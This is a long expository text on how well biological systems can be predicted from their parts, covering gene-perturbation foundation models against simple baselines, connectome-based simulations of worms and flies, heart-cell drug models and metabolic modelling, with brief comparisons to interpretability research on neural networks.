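In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other deep learning models (GEARS and CPA). Three of the foundation models were not designed to predict the effects of gene perturbations, so the team added a linear step to turn their outputs into predictions.

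The first test was about pairs of genes. In an existing dataset, biologists had turned up 100 genes one at a time, and 124 pairs of genes together, in a line of leukaemia cells. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the models on all the single changes and half of the pairs, and asked them to predict the other half. They repeated this with five random splits. One baseline always predicted no change. The other, the additive baseline, predicted

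expression after changing A and B = y_A + y_B − y₀,

where y_A and y_B are the average expression after each single change and y₀ is the expression of untreated cells. The values are logarithms, so adding them amounts to multiplying the effects. If A alone doubles the activity of some third gene and B alone triples it, the baseline predicts a sixfold rise.

The team measured error as the distance between predicted and observed expression over the 1,000 most active genes (the square root of the summed squared differences). All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline, which used no data on pairs. Other measures and other selections of genes gave the same overall result.

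Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested whether the large models could detect interactions, meaning cases where two changes together have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. They found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a pair of changes and a measured gene, or about 4%. The additive baseline can't predict any interactions, and none of the models detected them better than the baseline that predicts no change. The no-change baseline differs most from the sum when the separate effects are large, so it can detect some interactions where the combined effect is smaller than the sum, the most common kind they classified. The models rarely predicted that two changes would strengthen each other, and when they did, they were usually wrong.

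In the second test, the models had to predict the effect of changing a gene that nobody had changed in the training data. The simplest baseline was the average expression across all the training perturbations. A slightly better one was a linear model, which describes each measured gene with ten numbers, g, and each perturbed gene with ten more, p. It predicts

expression = gᵀWp + b,

where W is a ten-by-ten table of fitted weights and b is the measured gene's average. Across three datasets, no deep learning model consistently beat the linear model or even the average.

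This linear model, with p taken from perturbation experiments in a different cell line, was the best method overall. Representations that foundation models had learned from millions of undisturbed cells helped much less. Data from other interventions were therefore more useful for predicting the effects of interventions than a vast number of observations.

The study covered only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, and limited fine-tuning to three days. However, the team asked the models' developers to check its code. Other groups have reached similar conclusions, including Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*. More recently, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported the result in its title on four datasets.

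These results give only limited support to critics of mechanistic interpretability. The additive baseline outperformed everything else in the test, and it predicts the effect of two changes together from the effect of each alone, which is about as simple as prediction from parts can be. It failed on the few per cent of cases where the two changes interact, but so did the large models.

### Disputes over the measures

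An average does well partly because cells respond in similar ways to many different perturbations. *Systema*, a study of how to evaluate these models, found that simple averages performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets. *Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (2026) points out that some genes respond to almost every perturbation and others to almost none, so a model can score well by learning which genes tend to respond, without learning anything about the perturbations. The paper therefore proposes taking one gene at a time and scoring how well the model ranks the perturbations that might affect it.

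The usual measures reward different things:

| Measure | What it rewards | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from observed expression | Getting every gene's level nearly right | Cautious predictions close to the average do well |
| Correlation between predicted and observed changes | The right pattern of rises and falls | It ignores the size of the changes, and the shared response can raise it |
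| Discrimination between perturbations | Predictions that resemble the right perturbation more than the others | Exaggerated predictions can score higher |
| Overlap between lists of affected genes | Naming the right genes | Genes that respond to almost everything are easy to name |

Suppose a model predicts the pattern of changes perfectly but makes every change twice as large as it really is. Its correlation is 1, the best possible, but its predictions are just as far from the true changes as those of a baseline that predicts no change at all. A biologist looking for genes to investigate might find the model very useful, while someone choosing a drug dose might not.

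Defenders of large models have found measures on which those models do better than simple baselines. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that the question is still unresolved. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) reports that changing the measure also reverses the ranking of models that predict responses to unfamiliar drugs.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge

Competitions with hidden data should make it harder to choose a flattering test. The Arc Institute, which is unconnected to the Alignment Research Center, has run one each year since 2025. For the first, it measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells after turning down 300 genes, gave entrants some of the results and asked them to predict the rest. *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that over 300 teams made final submissions and that almost all the models did worse than the baseline on average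 error per gene. The scoring didn't penalise this, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two measures.

One of those measures, discrimination between perturbations, rose when entrants simply made their predictions larger. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that some people found transformed random data could outscore the top models. The winning team combined a neural network with ordinary statistics, including how often each gene had responded in the training data. A regression model of a type first described in 1970 finished 15th (Turbine, *How did we get a regression model to the top*, 2025).

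The second competition was harder because entrants had to predict the effects of turning down genes in cell lines for which they had seen only undisturbed cells, though they could train on any other data. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that the organisers doubled the number of scoring measures to six to make them harder to exploit.

The results came out in November 2026. The sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.4399, according to *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech. Illumina (2026) credits its Billion Cell Atlas, a huge collection of perturbation experiments. Two independent researchers, who used 222 sets of results from public studies, came second with 0.3348. The drug company Xaira came third with 0.3263. It had a foundation model trained on over 37 million cells, but combined the model's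 output with existing experiments.

All of the top five teams started from experiments on the same genes in other kinds of cell and adjusted the results. Of the 300 test genes, 298 already appeared in data from two other cell lines. Adjusting existing results is sensible, but it works only to the extent that cells respond alike. Arc's own analysis, as summarised by DeepTech, found that the top ten models in the validation round predicted far too similar responses to the same change in different cell lines. The similarity was between 0.77 and 0.89 in the predictions and 0.55 in the experiments. The models also predicted too many effects. A typical change significantly affected 22 to 44 genes in the validation experiments, but Illumina's model predicted about 500.

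The models scored lower on a line of brain cancer cells in which a typical change affected 102 genes, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two test lines. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said the models did not yet add much beyond what a direct measurement in another cell line provides. Biologists often mainly want to predict the response that is specific to the new cell.

### CellGemma's advance

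Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, describe a newer language model from Google DeepMind and its partners that has done better. It learned from more than 564 million cells, and its developers trained it to predict how each response differs from the average response, so that it couldn't do well just by learning the average.

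Repeats of the same experiment agree only partly, which limits how well any model can score. Across 32 tests on unfamiliar perturbations, cells or patients, CellGemma, a large, general model, recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% from predicting an average response. The best earlier model with similarly broad coverage recovered 31%, slightly less than the average.

CellGemma improved on the average baseline more for unfamiliar drugs than for unfamiliar genes. For unfamiliar drugs in one large dataset, the correlation between predicted and observed changes was 0.56, compared with 0.26 for the average baseline. For unfamiliar genes in four cell lines, CellGemma's correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.60, compared with 0.34 to 0.56 for the average baseline. The main comparison leaves out the additive baseline, which is the one a model needs to outperform on pairs of genes.

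The team then used CellGemma to screen 15,000 compounds for ones that might make thyroid cancer cells more vulnerable to an immune therapy, and tested some promising ones that were absent from the model's training data. Several increased the amount of the target protein on the cancer cells and helped immune cells kill them, though the effects varied between cell lines. These results are better evidence of the model's usefulness than a benchmark score. But a search needs only a few good suggestions among thousands, because experiments can eliminate the bad ones, while a safety forecast has to be right about the particular case it covers.

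### Why knocking out one gene can mislead

More than 80% of the genes in baker's yeast are non-essential, meaning that the yeast survives the loss of any one of them, according to *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models*. Many of these genes have backups. Two genes may belong to parallel pathways, either of which can keep the cell alive, so the cell dies only if it loses both. Cells can also compensate for a loss by adjusting the activity of other genes. A biologist who knocked out each gene in turn might therefore wrongly conclude that most of them do very little.

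To find these relationships, Costanzo and colleagues (2016) mapped interactions across about 23 million pairs of yeast genes. As *Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast* explains, researchers measure the size of a colony lacking both genes and compare it with the size predicted from the single mutants. Suppose that colonies reach 90% of normal size without gene A and 80% without gene B. If the effects are independent, the double mutant should reach 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. If it reaches only 20%, each gene was probably compensating for the loss of the other. If it reaches 80%, the genes may belong to the same pathway, which losing B had already disrupted.

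Costanzo and colleagues found interactions between about 900,000 pairs of genes, around 4% of those tested. Essential genes, which the team studied in weakened form because yeast can't live without them, had especially many partners. The team also used the map to work out what some obscure genes do, since genes with similar partners tend to have similar functions.

Even this map covers only growth and only pairs of genes, while yeast's roughly 6,000 genes form 36 billion sets of three. The effect of deleting two genes also depends on which outcome is measured. When another team deleted signalling genes in yeast and measured the expression of the rest, the most common pattern was mixed, with different groups of genes responding differently to the same double deletion. Two genes can therefore be interchangeable for one purpose but not for another.

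### Expression tests for breast cancer

Doctors treating early breast cancer often want to know whether a patient can safely avoid chemotherapy, and gene expression tests have been successful at helping them decide. Doctors rarely need to know how every gene in a tumour will respond to a change.

The MINDACT trial evaluated a test based on 70 genes. Among women whose tumours looked dangerous by ordinary clinical signs but low-risk by gene expression, about 95% of those who went without chemotherapy were alive five years later with no distant spread of the cancer. TAILORx used a 21-gene test and randomly assigned women with mid-range scores to hormone therapy with or without chemotherapy. The two groups did about equally well overall, although some women aged 50 or younger seemed to benefit from chemotherapy.

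The genes in a successful test do not necessarily drive the disease. Yet many cancer researchers studied a process in animals or in a dish, found a set of genes whose expression reflected it, and showed that the set predicted how long patients lived. From this they concluded that the process mattered in human cancer.

Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, checked this argument with sets of genes unrelated to breast cancer. One set reflected the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells, and another came from the brains of mice that had lost fights. For each set, they combined the genes into one score per patient, compared survival between the higher- and lower-scoring halves of 295 patients, and found that both sets predicted survival.

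They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer gene sets with 1,000 random sets of the same size. Twenty-eight did not predict survival significantly better than the random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes predicted survival at the usual significance threshold.

Nearly all of this comes from how fast the tumour's cells divide, which doctors had used for decades to judge breast cancers. Venet and colleagues built an index of cell division from 131 genes and found that 58% of the genes measured correlated with it. When they adjusted the data for the index, most of the sets' predictive power disappeared.

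A large random set works well because averaging removes noise. Suppose that each gene has a correlation of only r = 0.2 with cell division, and that the rest of its variation is independent of the other genes. The average of N such genes then has a correlation of

r√N / √(1 + (N − 1)r²)

with cell division. For 100 genes, this is 0.90. A set of poor indicators becomes an excellent one, and it makes little difference which genes are in it.

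*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, which defends a published set, objects that the irrelevant sets predicted only weakly. Death rates in the two groups they separated differed by a factor of 1.8 to 2.4, compared with a median of 3.8 for the published sets in the same data. It also objects that a real biological hypothesis specifies whether high expression is good or bad, whereas a random set could count as predictive in either case. Both objections have some merit, but neither explains why most published sets failed to outperform random sets of the same size. Venet and colleagues got similar results in a second group of patients, so the further objection that the study used only one is mistaken.

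A test can predict well without identifying what drives the disease, so the study doesn't undermine the chemotherapy tests. The study also doesn't prove that cell division is the driver. But the mechanism matters when researchers look for a treatment, because blocking a gene that merely accompanies fast division might not help the patient. It also matters for new groups of patients, because a test that worked well in one group could do badly in another. Signals of cell division predict outcomes mostly in tumours with oestrogen receptors, while immune genes help predict outcomes in some of the others.

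### The same problems in neural networks

Redundancy and interaction carry over most directly from biology to neural networks, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. Searching for backups is much easier in neural networks than in yeast, at least in small models, because researchers can ablate every pair of heads and test each pair on exactly the same inputs.

A shared response is also likely in neural networks, because damage to many different components can make a model generally worse. A forecast of an ablation's effect should therefore be more accurate than a guess based on the average effect of similar ablations. Without that baseline, a correct prediction that the model will get worse is weak evidence that anyone understands the component.

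Confounding is a problem in neural networks too, because many features may track something broad, such as the topic of a text, and so predict a model's answers without causing them, as attention patterns sometimes do. The arithmetic for random genes also applies to large sets of neurons. Researchers can compare a proposed feature with random ones, as Venet and colleagues did with genes, and then change that feature to see whether the model's answers change.

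Virtual cells do badly on unfamiliar cell types partly because the data are noisy, a problem AI researchers don't have. But even the best entries, which had data on what each gene did in dozens of other settings, predicted responses for the new cells that were too similar to those of the old ones. AI researchers can make the same mistake when they apply a circuit to new inputs.

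## Simulating nervous systems, hearts and bacteria from measured parts

Virtual cells learn mostly from the results of past experiments. Another approach is to measure an organism's parts, write rules for how each one works, and simulate what they do together. If the simulation behaves like the organism, the measurements and rules were good enough for that purpose. This worked for Jonas and Kording's chip, whose simulator ran real games from a wiring diagram. Living things are harder to simulate because biologists can rarely measure everything the rules require.

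### A complete map of a worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long, with 302 neurons. By 1986, biologists had mapped its nervous system, tracing the neurons through electron microscope images of very thin slices of the worm. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* describes a major gap in this early map, among neurons in the cord along the belly, but no other animal's wiring was nearly as well known.

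A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. It shows which neurons connect and how many synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another) each connection has. It often leaves unclear how strong a connection is, how quickly it acts and whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured the signals directly. They used worms whose neurons could be activated by a laser and glowed more brightly when active. In 113 worms, they activated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded. The recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, activating one neuron affected the other reliably enough to meet the team's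 strict statistical standard.

The team then simulated the same experiment from the connectome. They took the strength of each connection from the anatomy and its sign from gene expression, and made common assumptions about timing. Pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more in the experiment. But R² was below zero, which means the predictions were less accurate overall than guessing the average response every time.

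Randi and colleagues let a computer choose the connection strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, without adding any connections. The agreement improved but was still poor, so wrong guesses about strengths and signs were only part of the problem.

Some of the missing signals bypass synapses, carried by small proteins that neurons release into the surrounding fluid and that drift to other neurons. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when the team activated it. In mutant worms that can't release these proteins normally, the responses of three types of neuron shrank or vanished. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way. But the connectome predicted the mutants' responses poorly too, so these proteins can't explain the whole discrepancy.

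The measured responses were much more useful than the anatomy for predicting which neurons tend to be active together without stimulation, but the worms were immobilised and their genetic modifications had made them much less active than normal worms. Some of the simulation's errors may also come from its assumptions about timing and other properties of neurons, rather than from anything the map left out. In the virtual cell studies, too, perturbation data were more useful than a vast number of passive observations.

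### Many settings for one rhythm

A small group of neurons in crabs and lobsters produces a rhythm that moves part of the stomach. Three kinds of neuron fire in turn, and biologists have known for decades how they connect. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely the connection strengths and neuron properties must be set to produce the rhythm.

They simplified the circuit to three neurons and seven synapses. They used five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, including zero. Running every combination took 20,250,000 simulations. In 20% of them, the neurons fired in the right order. The team then measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst of firing, and compared them with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 simulated circuits, or 2.2% of the total, all 15 features were in the normal range.

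These successful circuits had little else in common. Every combination of neurons could produce a normal rhythm, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh had to be weak, as it is in real animals. Two circuits could produce almost the same rhythm even though their synaptic strengths and other electrical properties differed at least threefold.

A normal rhythm therefore reveals little about a circuit's settings, just as dozens of explanations can fit the behaviour of a small artificial network. The rhythm is also hard to predict from the wiring. Circuits with identical synapses produced very different rhythms when their neurons differed. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that the rhythm is more sensitive to changes in the neurons' own electrical properties than to changes in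 the synapses, and a wiring diagram doesn't record those properties.

*Models Wagging the Dog* (Nowotny and Rabinovich) questions whether a large collection of simulations can show how real circuits are built. But real animals do vary. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many of the properties that matter to the circuit differ between animals by a factor of two to six. Marder's team changed the temperature, acidity and potassium around the circuits of crabs. The rhythm survived large changes in all the animals, but under extreme conditions it broke down in ways that revealed the hidden differences. A model that matches an animal perfectly under normal conditions could therefore mispredict when the rhythm will fail.

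Other biological models have the same weakness. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska, 2026) cites a survey of 17 published models of biological systems. In every model, some parameters affected the output vastly more than others, so data on the output constrain the influential parameters tightly and the rest only weakly. The paper recommends building many models that fit the data equally well and comparing their predictions. If the models disagree, the data don't settle the question, but even models that agree may share a mistake.

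### Feeding responses from a fly's wiring

The worm and lobster results might suggest that wiring is nearly useless for prediction, but models of the fruit fly have done surprisingly well. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated a fly's central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections, using a very simple rule for each neuron. The voltage v of a neuron and the input g that it is receiving change as follows:

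dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / 20 ms and dg/dt = −g / 5 ms.

Here v₀ is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and returns to rest. Each of its synapses then raises or lowers g in the receiving neuron by 0.275 millivolts, depending on whether the sending neuron is excitatory or inhibitory. By these equations, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

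The only free parameter was the strength of a synapse, 0.275 millivolts. The team took the other electrical properties from earlier studies and used the same values for every neuron. A separate program had predicted from microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and this prediction determined whether the neuron excited or inhibited others in the model.

The researchers mostly tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. A neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. In the simulation, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire. When the team shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations.

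Shiu and colleagues used their model to predict whether activating each of 106 types of neuron alone would make MN9 fire, then tested the predictions in real flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make MN9 fire, and activating ten of them lifted the proboscis. Activating four of the other 95 types also lifted it. The model was therefore right about 101 types, or 95%, but predicting no effect for every type would have been right 87% of the time. The ten correct positive predictions are more impressive, because only 14 of the 106 types had any effect.

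The model also predicted that activating the taste neurons that respond to low concentrations of salt would stop a fly from extending its proboscis to weak sugar but not to strong sugar. This was unexpected because biologists suspected that these neurons attract flies, but experiments confirmed the prediction for both weak and strong sugar.

Of the model's 164 tested predictions about feeding and grooming, 91% were correct. Without the experiment in which most types of neuron did nothing, 84% were correct. Many of the errors have a plausible explanation. Neurons in the model fire only when something excites them, so inhibiting a resting neuron has no effect. The model was therefore wrong about a neuron that probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It was also wrong about a neuron that seems to release drifting signals like those in the worm.

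### Vision with 734 unknowns

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues dealt with the unmeasured properties differently. They simulated 45,669 neurons of 64 types from the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. The connectome determined which neurons connect and the relative strengths of connections between the same two types. This left 734 unknown numbers, including those for how quickly each type of neuron responds.

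They found these numbers by training the model, like an artificial network, to work out the direction of motion in video clips. They used no recordings from flies. They assumed that these neurons exist to detect motion, and that a model with the right wiring would need roughly the right settings to do it.

The team trained 50 models from different starting points and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Biologists already knew whether each of 32 types of neuron responds more strongly to a light coming on or going off, and the models' typical prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly identified the neurons that first detect the direction of motion.

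Both the wiring and the training were necessary. Models with the right wiring and random settings still predicted the light and dark preferences well, but they predicted direction poorly. Trained models that included only the connections between whole types of neuron, without the wiring of individual neurons, also did poorly.

Even the full combination didn't always give a single answer. One type of neuron responds to upward motion in real flies. Some of the 50 models predicted this, some predicted a preference for downward motion, and others predicted no preference. The three groups' average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the correct group was only slightly better. Measuring that neuron would rule out the wrong groups and also correct their predictions for two of the neurons that feed into it.

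In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a theory of when this kind of ambiguity arises. They use a "teacher" network to represent the real nervous system and a "student" network to represent the model. The two networks have the same connections, but their neurons and synapses have different properties. They train the student to reproduce the teacher's activity or perform the same task, then check whether the rest of the student's activity matches the teacher's.

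The connectome alone is often not enough to make a model match the real nervous system. According to an abstract of the work on World Wide (2024), a site for online seminars, recordings from a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity, and the theory can help researchers choose which neurons to record. This is encouraging because recording a few neurons is far easier than measuring all of them. It also explains why a connectome can be very useful in one study and fail in another, depending on what else the researchers know.

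Lappalainen and colleagues found that sparse wiring also makes a network's activity easier to predict. They trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to predict the activity of individual neurons from a map that showed which neurons connect but not how strongly. The typical correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections were present and 0.38 when 80% were. Once the map also included rough strengths, the correlation exceeded 0.9 in both cases.

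### Putting the fly in a body

In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems attracted much attention with a simulated fly whose brain model controlled a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that the fly performed several behaviours. The company's own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) more modestly describes the simulation as a work in progress. Critics at Carboncopies, a brain emulation foundation, objected that lifelike movement isn't enough and that researchers must also check whether activity in the simulated brain matches activity in a real one.

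The Transmitter's *digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* describes an experiment that supports this objection. Researchers sometimes connect a brain model to a body using reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. This training can reproduce a fly's behaviour even if the brain model is unrealistic. A team led by Bing Brunton showed this by connecting a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body, which then walked like a fly.

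Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used no training. They used a newer connectome that includes the nerve cord, which controls the legs, and kept every setting from the model of Shiu and colleagues. They first tested 15 pathways with known functions against criteria written down in advance, and seven passed. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2% of the target neuron's input. Some failures had a clear cause. For example, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump drives the jumping muscle mainly through a direct electrical connection, which this connectome doesn't record. When the team added that connection by hand, the pathway worked.

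They then gave the network a body and placed it among obstacles and odour sources. The fly reached 95% of the sources. When they rewired the network at random, keeping the number and signs of each neuron's connections the same, it reached only 18%. This looks like strong evidence that the real wiring makes the fly navigate.

Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the simulation and came to a different conclusion. Between the brain and the legs was a hand-written rule that turned the fly according to the difference in odour between its left and right sides. The network supplied one number, which determined whether the rule turned the fly towards the odour or away from it, and how strongly. The rebuilt fly didn't do quite as well as the original, but the results were clear:

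| Condition | Average sources reached, out of 32 |
| --- | --- |
| Real wiring | 22.8 |
| Shuffled wiring | 6.2 |
| Real wiring with the odour rule switched off | 1.9 |
| Random walk | 1.9 |
| Real wiring with the number fixed at 1 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring with the number fixed at 1 | 22.9 |

The real wiring mattered because it produced a large positive number, and the navigation came from the rule. Minnick and colleagues acknowledged that their tests don't show the connectome computes the turn. Comparing the connectome with a shuffled network is a good control, but it tests only the information the network passes to the rest of the simulation.

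Muñoz Arias also simulated two flies, one male and one female, with a complete connectome for each. With no added controller, both extended the proboscis in response to sugar and resisted when something pushed a leg joint. Neither could walk on six legs or stay upright in free flight, where the simulated fly tipped over within a quarter of a second. The missing coordination may depend on electrical connections, on chemicals that change how neurons behave, or on synapses whose strength doesn't match their number. Inaccuracies in the simulated body could also be responsible.

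The three main fly models therefore relied on different combinations of measurement and fitting:

| Model | Main measurements | Fitted numbers | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shiu and colleagues | Brain wiring and predicted signs | One | 164 predictions, 91% correct |
| Lappalainen and colleagues | Wiring of the motion pathways and signs | 734, by training on motion | Neural activity in 26 studies |
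| Minnick and colleagues | Wiring of the brain and nerve cord | None beyond those of Shiu and colleagues | Seven of 15 known pathways passed |

The review *Connectomes* describes such a simulation as "a twin of the wiring, run under assumed dynamics in a single state". It can be accurate where a reflex follows a short, strong path and the fly's internal state matters little. But flies use the same wiring when they are hungry, frightened or asleep, and a connectome doesn't show how those states change the result.

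### Heart cells and dangerous drugs

Simulations of heart cells have become accurate enough to compete with animal tests. With every heartbeat, the voltage across a heart cell's membrane rises sharply and then recovers, as sodium, calcium and potassium ions flow through channels in the membrane. Some drugs block a potassium channel and delay the recovery. This can cause a dangerous heart rhythm called torsades de pointes, which has forced companies to withdraw several drugs.

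The core of a heart-cell model is the equation

C dV/dt = −(I₁ + I₂ + I₃ + …),

where V is the voltage, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and each I is the current through one type of channel. Biologists have measured how individual channels open and close as the voltage changes, so the equations describe their behaviour over time as well as listing them.

Laboratories can also measure how strongly a drug blocks each channel. In the simplest case, the share of a channel's current that remains at drug concentration D is 1 / (1 + D/K), where K is the concentration that blocks half the current. If K is 1 unit, a concentration of 3 units leaves a quarter of the current. Researchers put the reduced currents into the voltage equation and calculate whether the voltage still recovers normally.

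A drug's effect on one channel isn't enough to predict whether it will cause torsades. Verapamil, a common heart drug, blocks the potassium channel responsible for many cases, but it rarely causes torsades because it also blocks calcium channels, which has an opposing effect. A rule based only on the potassium channel would wrongly classify verapamil as dangerous, but a model that includes both currents can classify it correctly.

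In *Human In Silico Drug Trials Demonstrate Higher Accuracy than Animal Models in Predicting Clinical Pro-Arrhythmic Cardiotoxicity*, Passini and colleagues (2017) tested 62 drugs on simulated human heart cells. Healthy cells differ in how many channels of each type they have, as lobsters' circuits do, so the team generated many versions of the model and kept 1,213 whose behaviour matched recordings from human cells. They simulated each drug at several doses in every version and looked for abnormal electrical recovery after each beat.

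Abnormal recoveries in the simulated cells predicted which drugs carry a risk of torsades in patients with 89% accuracy, compared with about 75% to 85% for animal tests. The animal figures came from other studies, so the two methods were not compared directly on the same drugs. Even so, the result is impressive for a simulation of single cells. Rabbits and dogs have whole hearts, but their channels differ from human ones, and having human channels seems to matter more for predicting this risk than having a whole heart.

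Simulating many versions of a cell also solves part of the problem that Prinz and colleagues identified, because nobody has to find the one correct set of values. A drug that disturbs only some of the simulated cells may be dangerous for people whose cells resemble them. The disturbed cells tended to be ones whose voltage recovers less easily even without the drug.

The model predicts one kind of harm through one well-studied mechanism. It can't predict whether a drug will damage the liver or slowly kill heart cells. It also needs measurements of the drug's effects on channels, so simulation can't completely replace laboratory experiments.

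### Predicting which genes a bacterium needs

Biologists have measured far less about the speed of most chemical reactions in a bacterium than about the channels in heart cells. Flux balance analysis compensates for this gap by relying on the fact that a cell can't use more of a substance than it takes in or makes, however fast its reactions run. It also assumes that the amount of each substance inside the cell stays roughly constant while the cell grows.

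Consider an imaginary bacterium with three reactions:

1. It takes in a sugar, A, at rate v₁, which can't exceed 10 units an hour.
2. It converts A into B at rate v₂.
3. It combines one unit of A with one unit of B to make one unit of new cell material, at rate v₃.

For the amounts of A and B to stay constant, production must equal consumption:

A: v₁ − v₂ − v₃ = 0

B: v₂ − v₃ = 0

The second equation means that v₂ = v₃. Substituting this into the first gives v₁ = 2v₃, so each unit of growth requires two units of sugar. Many sets of rates satisfy these equations, including all zeros. Researchers using flux balance analysis choose the solution with the fastest growth, assuming that evolution has made bacteria good at growing. The maximum sugar intake is 10, so the fastest growth is 5.

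To predict the effect of a gene knockout, researchers set the rate of the reaction that depends on the gene to zero. If v₂ = 0, then v₃ = 0 too, so the bacterium can't grow and the gene is essential.

Now suppose that it has a wasteful backup reaction that turns two units of A into one of B, at rate v₄. The equations become

A: v₁ − v₂ − v₃ − 2v₄ = 0

B: v₂ + v₄ − v₃ = 0

With the normal route intact, the fastest growth is still 5 and the backup is unused. Without the normal route, v₄ = v₃ and v₁ = 3v₃, so growth continues at about 3.3 and the gene is no longer essential. Compensation like this makes attention heads and yeast genes hard to study one at a time, but here the equations predict it, as long as the list of reactions includes the backup.

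Real models use the same calculation with thousands of reactions. In *The Escherichia coli MG1655 in silico metabolic genotype* (2000), Edwards and Palsson correctly predicted in 68 of 79 cases (86%) whether mutant bacteria would grow. In *iML1515, a knowledgebase that computes Escherichia coli traits* (2017), Monk and colleagues' model of 1,515 genes and 2,719 reactions predicted with 93.4% accuracy which genes the bacterium needs on 16 food sources.

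This accuracy somewhat overstates how well the model predicts which genes matter, because *E. coli* can do without most of its genes, and guessing that it doesn't need a given gene would usually be right. In *Evaluating E. coli genome-scale metabolic model accuracy with high-throughput mutant fitness data*, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) therefore recommend a measure that gives more weight to finding the essential genes. They also traced some apparent errors to the experiments. Several mutants seem to have obtained vitamins missing from their food, perhaps from neighbouring bacteria. The model correctly predicted that these mutants couldn't make the vitamins, and so wrongly predicted that they wouldn't grow.

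The effects of pairs of knockouts are much harder to predict. *An integrated approach to characterize genetic interaction networks in yeast metabolism* (Szappanos et al., 2011) found that flux balance analysis predicted only a small share of the interactions measured between yeast's metabolic genes. The constraints determine what a cell could do at best, but not which backup it will switch on or how quickly.

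### Whole-cell models

A more ambitious aim is to simulate everything that happens in a cell. *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (Karr and colleagues, 2012) simulates *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes. It divides the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and making proteins, and gives each its own mathematical model. The metabolism model, for example, uses flux balance analysis. The program runs the processes separately for one second of simulated time, combines their results, and repeats until the cell divides.

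The team took over 1,900 measured values from more than 900 publications. Some of the values came from other species because nobody had measured them in this bacterium. The simulated cells reproduced many known facts about the bacterium, including roughly how long it takes to divide.

They then removed each gene in turn. The model's predictions about which genes are essential agreed with experiments 79% of the time. But Glass and colleagues (2006), in *Essential genes of a minimal bacterium*, had found that 382 of *M. genitalium*'s 482 protein-coding genes were essential, so guessing that every gene is essential would also be right about 79% of the time. The two sets of genes aren't identical, but the whole-cell model clearly had little or no advantage over this guess in overall accuracy. Unlike the guess, it did identify some of the dispensable genes.

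The model was more useful when its predictions were wrong. In *Accelerated discovery via a whole-cell model*, Sanghvi and colleagues (2013) compared the model's predicted growth rates for 12 mutants with measured rates. They used the discrepancies to identify enzymes whose speeds probably differed from those in the model, and experiments confirmed some of the revised speeds. This was a scientific success, but it used the whole cell's behaviour to correct the description of its parts.

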